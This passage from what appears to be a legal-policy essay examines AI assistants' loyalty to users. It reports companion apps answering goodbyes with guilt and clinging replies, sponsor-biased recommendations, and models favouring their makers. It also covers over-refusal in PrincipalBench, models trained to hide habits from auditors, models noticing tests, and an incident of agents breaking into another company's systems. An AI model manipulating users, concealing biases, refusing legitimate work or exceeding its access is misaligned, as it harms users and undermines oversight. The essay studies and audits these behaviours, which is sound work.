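It is harder to show a transaction that calls for explanation. A $20 monthly subscription doesn't, because plenty of people pay that much for something they enjoy. Lord Nicholls, in *Etridge*, thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every gift from a child to a parent, or every dealing between a client and a solicitor. Continued use fits the doctrine even less well. A conversation transfers no property, so a court would have nothing to set aside unless it treated the user's attention as a payment, which would be a considerable stretch.

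The doctrine of undue influence could help a few people with large losses. Suppose a companion tells a lonely user that it feels forgotten when she brings it no gifts, and she spends $6,000 of a $30,000 salary on virtual roses in four months. Enjoyment doesn't readily explain a sum that large, so it seems fair to make the company justify it. But the doctrine would do little about a company that uses attachment to collect $20 a month from each of a million subscribers, and a duty of loyalty would matter more in that case.

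### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence of apps obstructing exit. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye to the chatbot, and the share rose as conversations got longer. A company can therefore often tell when an engaged user is about to leave.

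The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded each reply to the farewell for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, or 37.4% across these five apps. In many replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back.

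The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative reply in 200 attempts. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons. One app is not enough to prove that the business model made the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The audit is weaker evidence of what the other companies intended. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so the company may not have written the manipulative ones. It still controls the model that generates their replies, and it earns money from engagement.

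De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
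| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the plain goodbye. Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75.4% the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they were polite about it. One participant, whose character had just grabbed them, offered to reconnect "after 8:00 pm EST".

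Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that design can cause people to stay longer than they meant to, but it isn't evidence of dependence. The participants had met Jessie only fifteen minutes earlier, and most of the replies kept them for less than an extra minute. The tactics may not be profitable either. In a later experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, which a company would miss if it measured only session length.

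### Whether chatbots make people dependent

OpenAI and MIT tested for dependence in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questions they had registered in advance. One was whether the engaging voice would change people's loneliness and emotional dependence, with dependence measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

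This trial had a reasonable chance of showing whether an engaging manner makes people dependent within a month, but it found no clear and consistent effect of the assigned voice or topic. People who used the chatbot more did end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

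Surveys have the same weakness. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who already used companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, but the chatbot might have displaced their friends or filled an existing gap. Problematic use was highest in two of the user groups the researchers identified, "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". The second name suggests that a person can be dependent on a companion chatbot and fairly content.

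An update to Replika comes closer to showing cause and effect. In early 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from its companions. Lange summarises a study of the update by De Freitas and others, who found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their closest human friend. After the undisclosed change, the share of posts about mental health in a user forum rose roughly fivefold. Because the company, not the users, chose the date, the update probably caused much of the distress. This shows what a company can do to people who are already attached, but not how they became attached, and the people who post in a forum may be the most upset.

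Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of user autonomy in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe "disempowerment potential", though the rate was much higher when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations the assistant passed firm moral judgment on people who were not there, and in others it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. A woman who has Claude write every difficult text to her husband may find it harder to write the next one herself.

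The study measured the potential for disempowerment, so it does not show that any of these users lost the ability to decide for themselves. The rate rose over time, but that could reflect changes in the model, in its users or in what they asked about. The study may also undercount dependence, which develops over many conversations that each look harmless. Users rated conversations with more disempowerment potential more highly, so a developer that trains on user approval may be encouraging such conversations without meaning to.

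None of this research shows that a company's design made people lastingly dependent. That gap matters a good deal for anyone who wants to ban a particular design because of its effects, but less for a claim of disloyalty, which depends on why the provider acted and does not require harm.

### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

The Washington State Legislature has acted without waiting for that evidence. Its *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. The law lists eight of these techniques, which it describes as causing the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user".

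Most of the eight techniques the law covers fit the test for disloyal dependence. The law covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account, as well as statements that discourage breaks. It also covers output designed to isolate the user from family or friends or to make the chatbot their only emotional support, and any encouragement to keep things from parents. Three more techniques are prompts to return for companionship, excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, and requests for gifts or purchases that supposedly maintain the relationship. The eighth, mimicking a romance, has more to do with protecting children than with loyalty.

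Liability under the law does not depend on whether the operator profits, so a claimant does not have to prove a motive, though the phrase "designed to" makes purpose relevant for some of the techniques. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticized the bill's definitions as vague while it was before the legislature, and the final text does not explain when praise becomes excessive. A tutor that calls every essay brilliant is probably giving excessive praise, but many cases will be harder to judge.

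Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state companion bot laws, of which only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force at the start of September 2026. California's law doesn't limit engagement optimization (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), but it requires operators to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. Other states have put their rules on manipulation under extra duties toward minors, which New York's law lacks.

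Hawaii's law has extra duties toward minors, and its stated purpose includes protecting consumers from "manipulative, deceptive, or unsafe design practices". Its drafters seem to have had trouble defining dependence. The conference committee deleted the bill's definitions of "emotional attachment" and "emotional dependency", according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026).

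Oregon's law is the most similar to Washington's list. It also takes effect in 2027 and limits these rules to minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from using variable rewards or affirmations to maximise engagement. They must also take such measures to stop it from answering a goodbye with simulated loneliness or otherwise trying to arouse guilt, which is close to what De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Colorado's law targets responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". It covers "optimizing" such a response as well as writing one, so it may extend to how a developer trains the model.

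China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, also cover adults. According to Just Security, they apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An earlier draft, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene if they found addiction.

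### An adult who wants a companion

The American laws mostly restrict these techniques only for minors, although The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged Washington to protect everyone because "many adults are vulnerable too". There is a reasonable case for leaving adults out, since some may benefit from a companion they depend on. A seventy-year-old widower, for example, might talk to a companion every evening, knowing it is software. He might sleep better and look forward to the evenings, and after a year find it hard to stop. It is not obvious why a company or a court should treat his attachment as an injury, when people also come to depend on spouses, churches and dogs. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard, and Washington's legislature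 accepted that companions may offer "accessible emotional support".

Lange's account of good faith supports the widower to a surprising extent. Good faith limits the grounds on which a developer may use its authority, even when it uses that authority competently and earns nothing from it. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests well but lets her own ideology guide her choices. She breaches good faith even though the beneficiary loses no money. Similarly, someone who signs up for an assistant has not signed up for "a developer-curated vision of the user's good". If the company decides that the widower ought to see more people and makes his companion colder, it wrongs him, even if it is right about what is good for him.

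This protection has limits. Lange gives developers wide latitude in the first design, since users then choose the product as it is. A company may also change the product later to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors, if that is its real reason and it tells users about the change. Replika's removal of erotic role-play could have been legitimate for one of these reasons, but the company's silence about it would still have been a failure of candour. If a company's only reason is its own view of what is good for users, Lange requires a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

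Good faith therefore rules out a general campaign against attachment, but it doesn't excuse the practices that loyalty forbids. The widower chose to have a companion, but he also chooses to end the conversation when he says goodnight, and a companion that begs him to stay is working against that choice. An adult who knowingly picks a possessive character can still have one, as long as it sulks only within the story and not when he tries to cancel.

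The argument from choice is weakest when the product may have changed what the user wants. Suppose the widower says after two years that he no longer cares to see his friends. He may mean it, or two years of easy company may have made friends seem like hard work. Lange admits that somebody has to judge whether a user knows what he wants, and that this would ordinarily be the developer. He would have independent reviewers check the developer's judgment against users' interests. This keeps the developer from deciding in its own favour, but it gives the reviewers no criterion. They could at least ask what the user wanted when he signed up, and whether he still wants it once he is told what has changed.

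### Using attachment and failing to notice it

Suppose the company that makes the widower's companion finds that 90% of users who have stopped mentioning friends renew their subscriptions, compared with 60% of other users. The company then has the character message isolated users every evening to say that it has missed them, and keeps whichever wording produces the most renewals. This is disloyal because the company has identified its most attached users and is using their attachment to sell subscriptions. It would be disloyal even if the widower liked the messages and never lost a friend.

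Now suppose the company never ran the analysis. The character is warm because testers preferred it that way, it sends no messages, and it lets users leave the first time they say goodbye. Over a year, several thousand subscribers stop talking about anyone else. None of them notices, because each evening is much like the one before. Nobody at the company looks for the pattern, though they could find it in the company's own records within a week.

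Nothing here suggests that the company put its own interest first, so the fault is carelessness. In Lange's view, a developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect an accumulating harm and doesn't, even if it could not have prevented the harm. He requires only reasonable monitoring, but he wants outside reviewers with access to the company's data and cost figures to check any claim that monitoring costs too much. He cites a 2026 analysis of companion-chat logs by Moore and colleagues as a sign that such monitoring is feasible.

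A company might avoid the question by building an app whose conversations it cannot read. Lange accepts this if the aim is to protect users' privacy, but not if it is to avoid learning what the company has a duty to know. He also recognises that monitoring gives the developer more power over users. The example supports this, because the careful company and the disloyal one would run the same analysis, so the people who look for harm need to keep their results from those trying to raise renewals.

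If the careless company runs the analysis, sees that isolated subscribers renew more often, and leaves everything as it is for that reason, it has become disloyal too. It would also breach good faith by making every companion colder overnight. It could tell its subscribers what it found and let them choose whether they want a companion that asks after their friends.

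## Testing an assistant's behaviour for disloyalty

A company can search its own records for signs that a design works against users. Everyone else usually has only the assistant's answers, and a single answer is poor evidence. Consumer Reports imagines a man, Bob, asking an AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. If the agent recommends a brand that pays the agent's provider a commission, the payment may have decided the recommendation, but the brand may also be the best in Bob's price range. The transcript could look the same either way. Bob would have trouble telling, since most readers in the bookshop experiment noticed no bias even when the chatbot was pushing certain books.

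To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the agent would have recommended if nobody had paid. We can estimate that well from several hundred conversations, but not from one.

### The paired test

A paired test runs the same request many times with one factor changed and compares the answers. To test the dishwasher agent for bias towards a sponsor, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write realistic requests, and fix their wording, the products on offer and the prices.
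2. Prepare two versions of the system prompt that differ only in the sponsor. One names brand A and the other names brand B.
3. Put the products in random order in every run, since a model may favour whichever comes first.
4. Run each version several hundred times in fresh conversations, alternating between them so that an update halfway through affects both equally.
5. Record which brand each answer recommends, without knowing which version produced it, and compare the rates.

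To look for bias towards the provider's own products, the tester changes the stated owner of a brand instead of the sponsor.

Suppose the agent recommends brand A in 232 of 400 runs (58%) when A is the sponsor and in 164 of 400 (41%) when it isn't. The gap is 17 percentage points. Some gap would appear by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. The standard error, which is the typical size of such chance variation, is

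√(0.58 × 0.42/400 + 0.41 × 0.59/400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 17 gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 24 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation.

Smaller biases need far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, the tester needs this many runs for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)/0.05² ≈ 1,560

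The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With only 400 runs per version, the tester would miss this bias about 70% of the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a one-point bias takes nearly 40,000 runs per version. A bias that small would still gain an operator 10,000 sales over a million recommendations.

The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs by using each of 400 requests once with each sponsor. Suppose 100 answers switch to brand A when it becomes the sponsor and 32 switch away from it. The net change is 68 answers, or 17 points as before. McNemar's test, the standard method for matched pairs, checks whether a split of 100 to 32 could plausibly occur by chance if switches in either direction were equally likely. In this example, matching narrows the interval to about 12 to 22 points.

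### Ruling out a reaction to the wording

The tester has also changed the prompt's wording, and models react to wording changes that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of gender bias, because the model also changed 14.1% of its answers when they merely paraphrased a sentence. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase did. The stricter comparison still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

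The dishwasher test therefore needs a third version, in which the system prompt mentions brand A in a sentence of similar length with no commercial content, such as where the company has its headquarters. If the agent then recommends A in 55% of runs, mentioning the name explains most of the gap. This wouldn't clear an operator that had put the name in the prompt because A paid for it, but it would change the explanation of how the payment affected the recommendations.

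An outsider normally can't edit a deployed assistant's system prompt, so Wu and colleagues wrote their own. An outsider could test the actual product by recording its recommendations before and after a sponsorship deal begins, then comparing the change with any change in a rival assistant's recommendations over the same weeks.

### Finished tasks and goodbyes

To test for engagement optimization, the tester changes only the version of the assistant. She writes conversations in which the user has what they came for and says something like "Thanks, that's everything." She sends them to the old and new versions and counts the replies that open a new topic or discourage the user from leaving. If the share of such replies rises from 12% to 19% over 1,000 runs of each version, the increase is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10.

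Some replies that keep users from leaving may be useful, so the tester should also include conversations where something important is unfinished, such as one where a tenant says goodbye before learning that her claim has a deadline. If a new version keeps users longer only in these conversations, it has probably improved. If it also keeps them longer when the task is finished, it is harder to see how the change serves them.

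The tester can also give both versions the same task and count the messages each needs to complete it. This would catch an assistant that doesn't pressure people to stay when they want to leave, but takes three times as many messages to write the tenant's letter.

When comparing two versions of a companion app, the tester should use the same characters in both, since users may have written them. Outside testers have to plan ahead for such comparisons because companies often withdraw the old version.

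### Repeating the flight experiment

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Andreas Maier and colleagues reran Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They reproduced the main finding. The ten models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten did so more often when the traveller seemed wealthy.

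The replication also confirmed that the size of the commission mattered little. In a separate set of 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by 78 to 80 points.

The researchers then tried something new, which was to add a short sentence to the user's request.

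| Addition to the request | Sponsored picks, ten downloadable models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

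In the 1,000 matched pairs from the downloadable models, the user's request for a table eliminated 465 sponsored recommendations and introduced only 6. On GPT-4o, the request lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations to zero, a better result than any of the operator-side measures tested. A system prompt telling the model to consider only the customer's interests lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

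The title overstates the table's role. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4% on the ten models. Nobody tested a table without that instruction, so we don't know how well one would protect a traveller who also cares about comfort and can't simply ask for the cheapest flight.

The researchers consider teaching people to write such requests the strongest remedy they measured. It is cheap and worth doing, but it helps only people who already suspect a problem, and a client of a loyal adviser shouldn't need to know the right phrase. Because a bias can nearly disappear under one wording and reach 80% under another, a provider could choose test requests that make its assistant look impartial.

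Nobody tested such a remedy for payday loans. When the researchers reran that experiment, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in 200 of 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to support that estimate, because even if all 30 were genuine promotions, up to about 10% of the rest might not be, though the rate would still be very high.

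### Errors in scoring

The team's first attempt at the replication produced badly wrong numbers. They had followed the published description, which left out details of the scoring, and they used language models to judge the replies, as most studies of this size do. Three errors each moved a rate by tens of points:

- They allowed the judge too little text. It used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the software marked every trial "unclear". The sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when the original results implied about 65%.
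- Several models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored a blank reply, and the judge never saw what the model had recommended.
- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. Concealment came out at 3%, whereas the final average for the ten models was 72%.

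The measured rate also depended on the judge. Of the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, and the smaller GPT-4o mini classified 71% that way. But with all three judges the team tried, the request for a table cut the rate to below 2%. A comparison between conditions is more reliable than a single rate, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient is usually so in both.

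The third error is an exception, and it can bias a paired test. The word "sponsor" appears in the model's reasoning only when there is a sponsor, so a judge that reacts to the word errs in only one condition. A careful tester shows the judge only what the user would see and reads a sample of the replies herself.

The replication also suggests that a test result can go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the original study's fitted equation implied about 71%. The researchers think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model offered under that name. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first was observed and the second estimated, but the same comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a gap of only 9 points.

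### Whether models protect their makers

A tester can change the sponsor in a prompt but not which company trained a model, so Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, compared different companies' models. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The 25 templates included questions about whether the story's author was fair and whether the user should boycott the company. Judge models scored how favourable each answer was without being told which model had written it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that suited the results.

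Some companies' scandals are milder than others, so a test must do more than check whether models describe their own maker more favourably. Suppose a company's models average 0.50 on stories about that company and 0.40 on stories about its rivals, on a scale where 1 is entirely favourable. If the rivals' models average 0.46 and 0.40 on the same two sets of stories, then 0.06 of the 0.10 gap comes from the stories themselves. Finke and Casper call the remaining 0.04 partiality. Their statistical model makes this correction and also adjusts for differences between judges and between templates.

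| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are fairly small. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.15.

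Nobody could see effects of this size in one chat. A user shared a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and asked what to do. In one of the more favourable answers, Claude Opus 4.7 advised keeping the subscription. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that advice, but an independent adviser might well have said the same.

The explanation may be partly innocent. Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was genuine in about 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies, according to a keyword search. These results hardly changed after correcting for events that happened after a model's training data ends, which it might doubt for that reason. Two Claude models also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that their view deserved some scepticism, which no other model in the study did.

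The study doesn't show why the partiality exists. A company might have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, which would be disloyal if the company owed users loyalty. It might instead have caused the bias by accident, for instance by training on text written by its own employees. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might have come to protect its maker without anyone intending it. In the last two cases, the company would initially be careless at most, but Lange's argument about sycophancy would apply once the company knew of the bias and left it alone because it was useful.

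### Loyalty under pressure from a third party

An agent can also fail its user by giving in to the person it is dealing with. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks in which an agent represents one person while talking to another. In one task, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know, and the buyer presses the agent for the owner's lowest price. The agent fails if it reveals that price, gives in to the pressure, or reveals that the owner is keen to sell.

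An agent also fails if it refuses to cooperate with its owner. For example, it must summarize her own notes if she asks. Without such tasks, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Nine of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. They leaked secrets less often than the better models did, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them at the top.

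Li and Shi then wrote a system prompt telling the agent, among other things, to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims it can't verify. In one set of runs this cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it made the models that already refused too often refuse even more. Some agents also mistook their own client for the stranger. This happened in 9 of 12 test conversations, and in 3 of 12 once each message had a speaker label.

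None of the methods they tried kept both leaks and refusals low, and they argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. That claim goes further than the evidence, which comes largely from small models on a core of 36 tasks. The other party was always a language model, and a human negotiator might be more resourceful. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate customers' bills.

PrincipalBench doesn't test for the conflict of interest at the centre of the duty of loyalty, because the provider never stands to gain in its tasks. An agent could pass every task and still steer the car's owner towards a dealer that pays its provider. The refusal tasks are still a useful addition to a paired test, because an assistant that declines to recommend any dishwasher shows no bias towards the sponsor but doesn't help Bob.

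### What tests of answers miss

Finding no bias in a test sets an upper limit on how common the bias is. If none of 400 answers shows the bias, it could still occur in about 0.75% of conversations, which is 7,500 a day for a service that handles a million daily.

Personalised behaviour is harder to find because testers usually start with a blank account, while a real user may have a two-year history. An assistant might push expensive products only on people who have mentioned an inheritance, and a tester would miss this unless some of the test accounts had mentioned one. Averages can also mislead. If an assistant favours a sponsor when talking to wealthy users and disfavours it when talking to poorer ones, the two biases could cancel out.

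Companies also update their models, as GPT-4o's lower rate suggests, so a test result may not apply to the same provider's assistant a few months later. Test reports should therefore name the version and the date.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them. At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. These models may be fairer or better at noticing tests, and the study doesn't show which. Basing the questions on real users' requests would make tests harder to recognise.

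Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tests of outputs alone can miss narrow hidden loyalties, but checks of the training data can reveal them.

### Access to weights and training data

With enough access, an auditor can examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much such access helps in three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

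The first audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped a lot, but access to the model's internals helped little. A paired test for sponsor bias also measures a gap between outputs, so a tester who only wants to know whether the bias exists probably gains more from extra runs than from access to the weights.

This changes if the developer might cheat. In the second audit, a dishonest developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. When the auditor saw only the final predictions, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better as it saw more of the model's internals, which are harder to fake consistently. This was a small-scale demonstration using tiny classifiers.

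The third audit looked for lies in the answers of four large language models. The researchers scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 examples of the models' text, and 0.92 with only 100 examples plus one layer of activations. But an auditor that averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on managed only 0.67 on average on new kinds.

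Even a perfect lie detector might miss disloyalty, since the models in the flight and bookshop experiments rarely lied.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested methods of finding hidden behaviour more generally. They trained 56 versions of one model, each to have one of 14 unwanted habits and not to admit to it. Some of these habits, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, are directly relevant to disloyalty. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit.

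The investigator included the right answer 35.5% of the time when it used only ordinary conversation. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding, because these appear in everyday answers. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read the internals helped with some models, but did worse than ordinary conversation on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

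This result seems to conflict with an earlier auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. In that game, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team with access only to its answers did not. The two results are compatible if much of the successful team's advantage came from the training data, which the investigator in AuditBench did not have. In both studies, researchers had deliberately implanted the habits, and a bias that emerges gradually from user ratings may be harder to find.

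Training data can also help to explain a bias. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes how auditors search and cluster this data to trace suspicious behaviour to its source. Suppose a paired test finds that an assistant favours one airline even though the prompt names no sponsor. If the training examples consistently rank that airline first, the auditor has a likely cause. She can then check the company's records to find out who wrote the examples.

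Outside auditors often get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### Asking the model for its reasons

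It would be much easier to ask the assistant why it chose the sponsored dishwasher. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find the sponsor mentioned there.

A model can give reasons that omit what changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls this an "unverbalized bias" and defines it with a paired test. A factor counts if changing it shifts the model's decisions by more than chance would and the model's reasoning doesn't cite it as a justification. The definition is fairly lenient towards the model, since even a remark that the factor played no part counts as citing it.

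If the agent says it chose brand A for its quiet motor, the tester can give brand B an equally quiet one. If the agent still prefers A, and switches to B only when B becomes the sponsor, the motor was not the deciding reason.

Reasoning that does mention the sponsor is more useful, because it at least shows that the information reached the model. A confession still needs checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' activations to try to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads and found the real habit in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it only talked to the models.

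## Proving a breach in law

A paired test measures how an assistant behaves across hundreds of conversations, but a lawsuit is usually about what it did to one person. In most civil cases the claimant has to prove every part of the claim, so if nobody can say why the model recommended a certain product, the claimant loses. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement, which help keep human agents honest, will work as well on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. Fiduciary law reduces the problem by making the fiduciary prove some facts the claimant can't see.

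### How the burden of proof shifts

Someone who sues a fiduciary for disloyalty has to show that the defendant owed her loyalty, and that it had a conflict of interest or profited from its position. The defendant must then prove that she gave fully informed consent. If it can't, she wins, even without evidence that the conflict changed any decision. (Undue influence shifts the burden in a similar way, but only if the transaction calls for an explanation.)

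*Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005) shows how strictly English courts treat a breach of loyalty. Two sisters bought a London hotel together with Al-Saraj, a businessman they trusted. He told them he was contributing £500,000 in cash, but the seller had credited him with that sum, partly as a commission for bringing the sisters in. The trial judge found that they would have bought the hotel even if they had known, but would have asked for a larger share of the profit. Al-Saraj argued that he owed them only the extra share they would have asked for. The Court of Appeal, by a majority, made him give up his whole profit.

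Lord Eldon justified such strictness in *Ex parte James* (1803) on the ground that in most of these cases no court can find out what really happened. In *Murad*, Lady Justice Arden suggested that a modern court often could, and that a future court might therefore soften the rule. The Supreme Court declined to soften it in *Rukhadze*. AI assistants make Lord Eldon's reason persuasive again, because even a modern court would struggle to establish what a model would have told a particular user if nobody had paid.

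American company law is more forgiving. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court required directors who stood on both sides of a deal to show that it was entirely fair, in its price and in how they had handled it. Under this rule, a provider could argue that its partner's product was as good and as cheap as any other. But it would have to prove this, so it would still need to explain the model.

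A legislature can shift the burden of proof without making anyone a fiduciary. Under the UK's Consumer Credit Act, once a borrower alleges that his relationship with a lender is unfair, the lender has to prove that it is fair. In *Hopcraft*, the court found that the car dealers owed no duty of loyalty, but one of the three buyers still won under the Act. The lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of the total that buyer was paying for credit, and the court held that the buyer's relationship with the lender was unfair.

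### What a claim would require

Suppose a company advertises its AI assistant as "on your side," and the assistant finds home insurance for a user. The insurer pays the company $20 for each policy sold. The user finds out and sues.

She should start by collecting the advertisement, the sign-up screen and her chats, because the hardest part of her case is showing that the company owed her a duty of loyalty. Marks thinks courts can infer the duty from facts like these, while Genasci Smith and colleagues expect they won't without a statute. She then needs evidence of the payment. Either a referral code in the link to the insurer or a page where the company recruits business partners might be enough. She doesn't need access to the model. A paired test would strengthen her case, but she can win without one if the company was a fiduciary and took the money.

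The company would have to produce the notice it showed her on that day and prove that she understood what she was agreeing to. It could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows why the model chose this insurer, although in an ordinary claim the user would lose for lack of evidence on that point.

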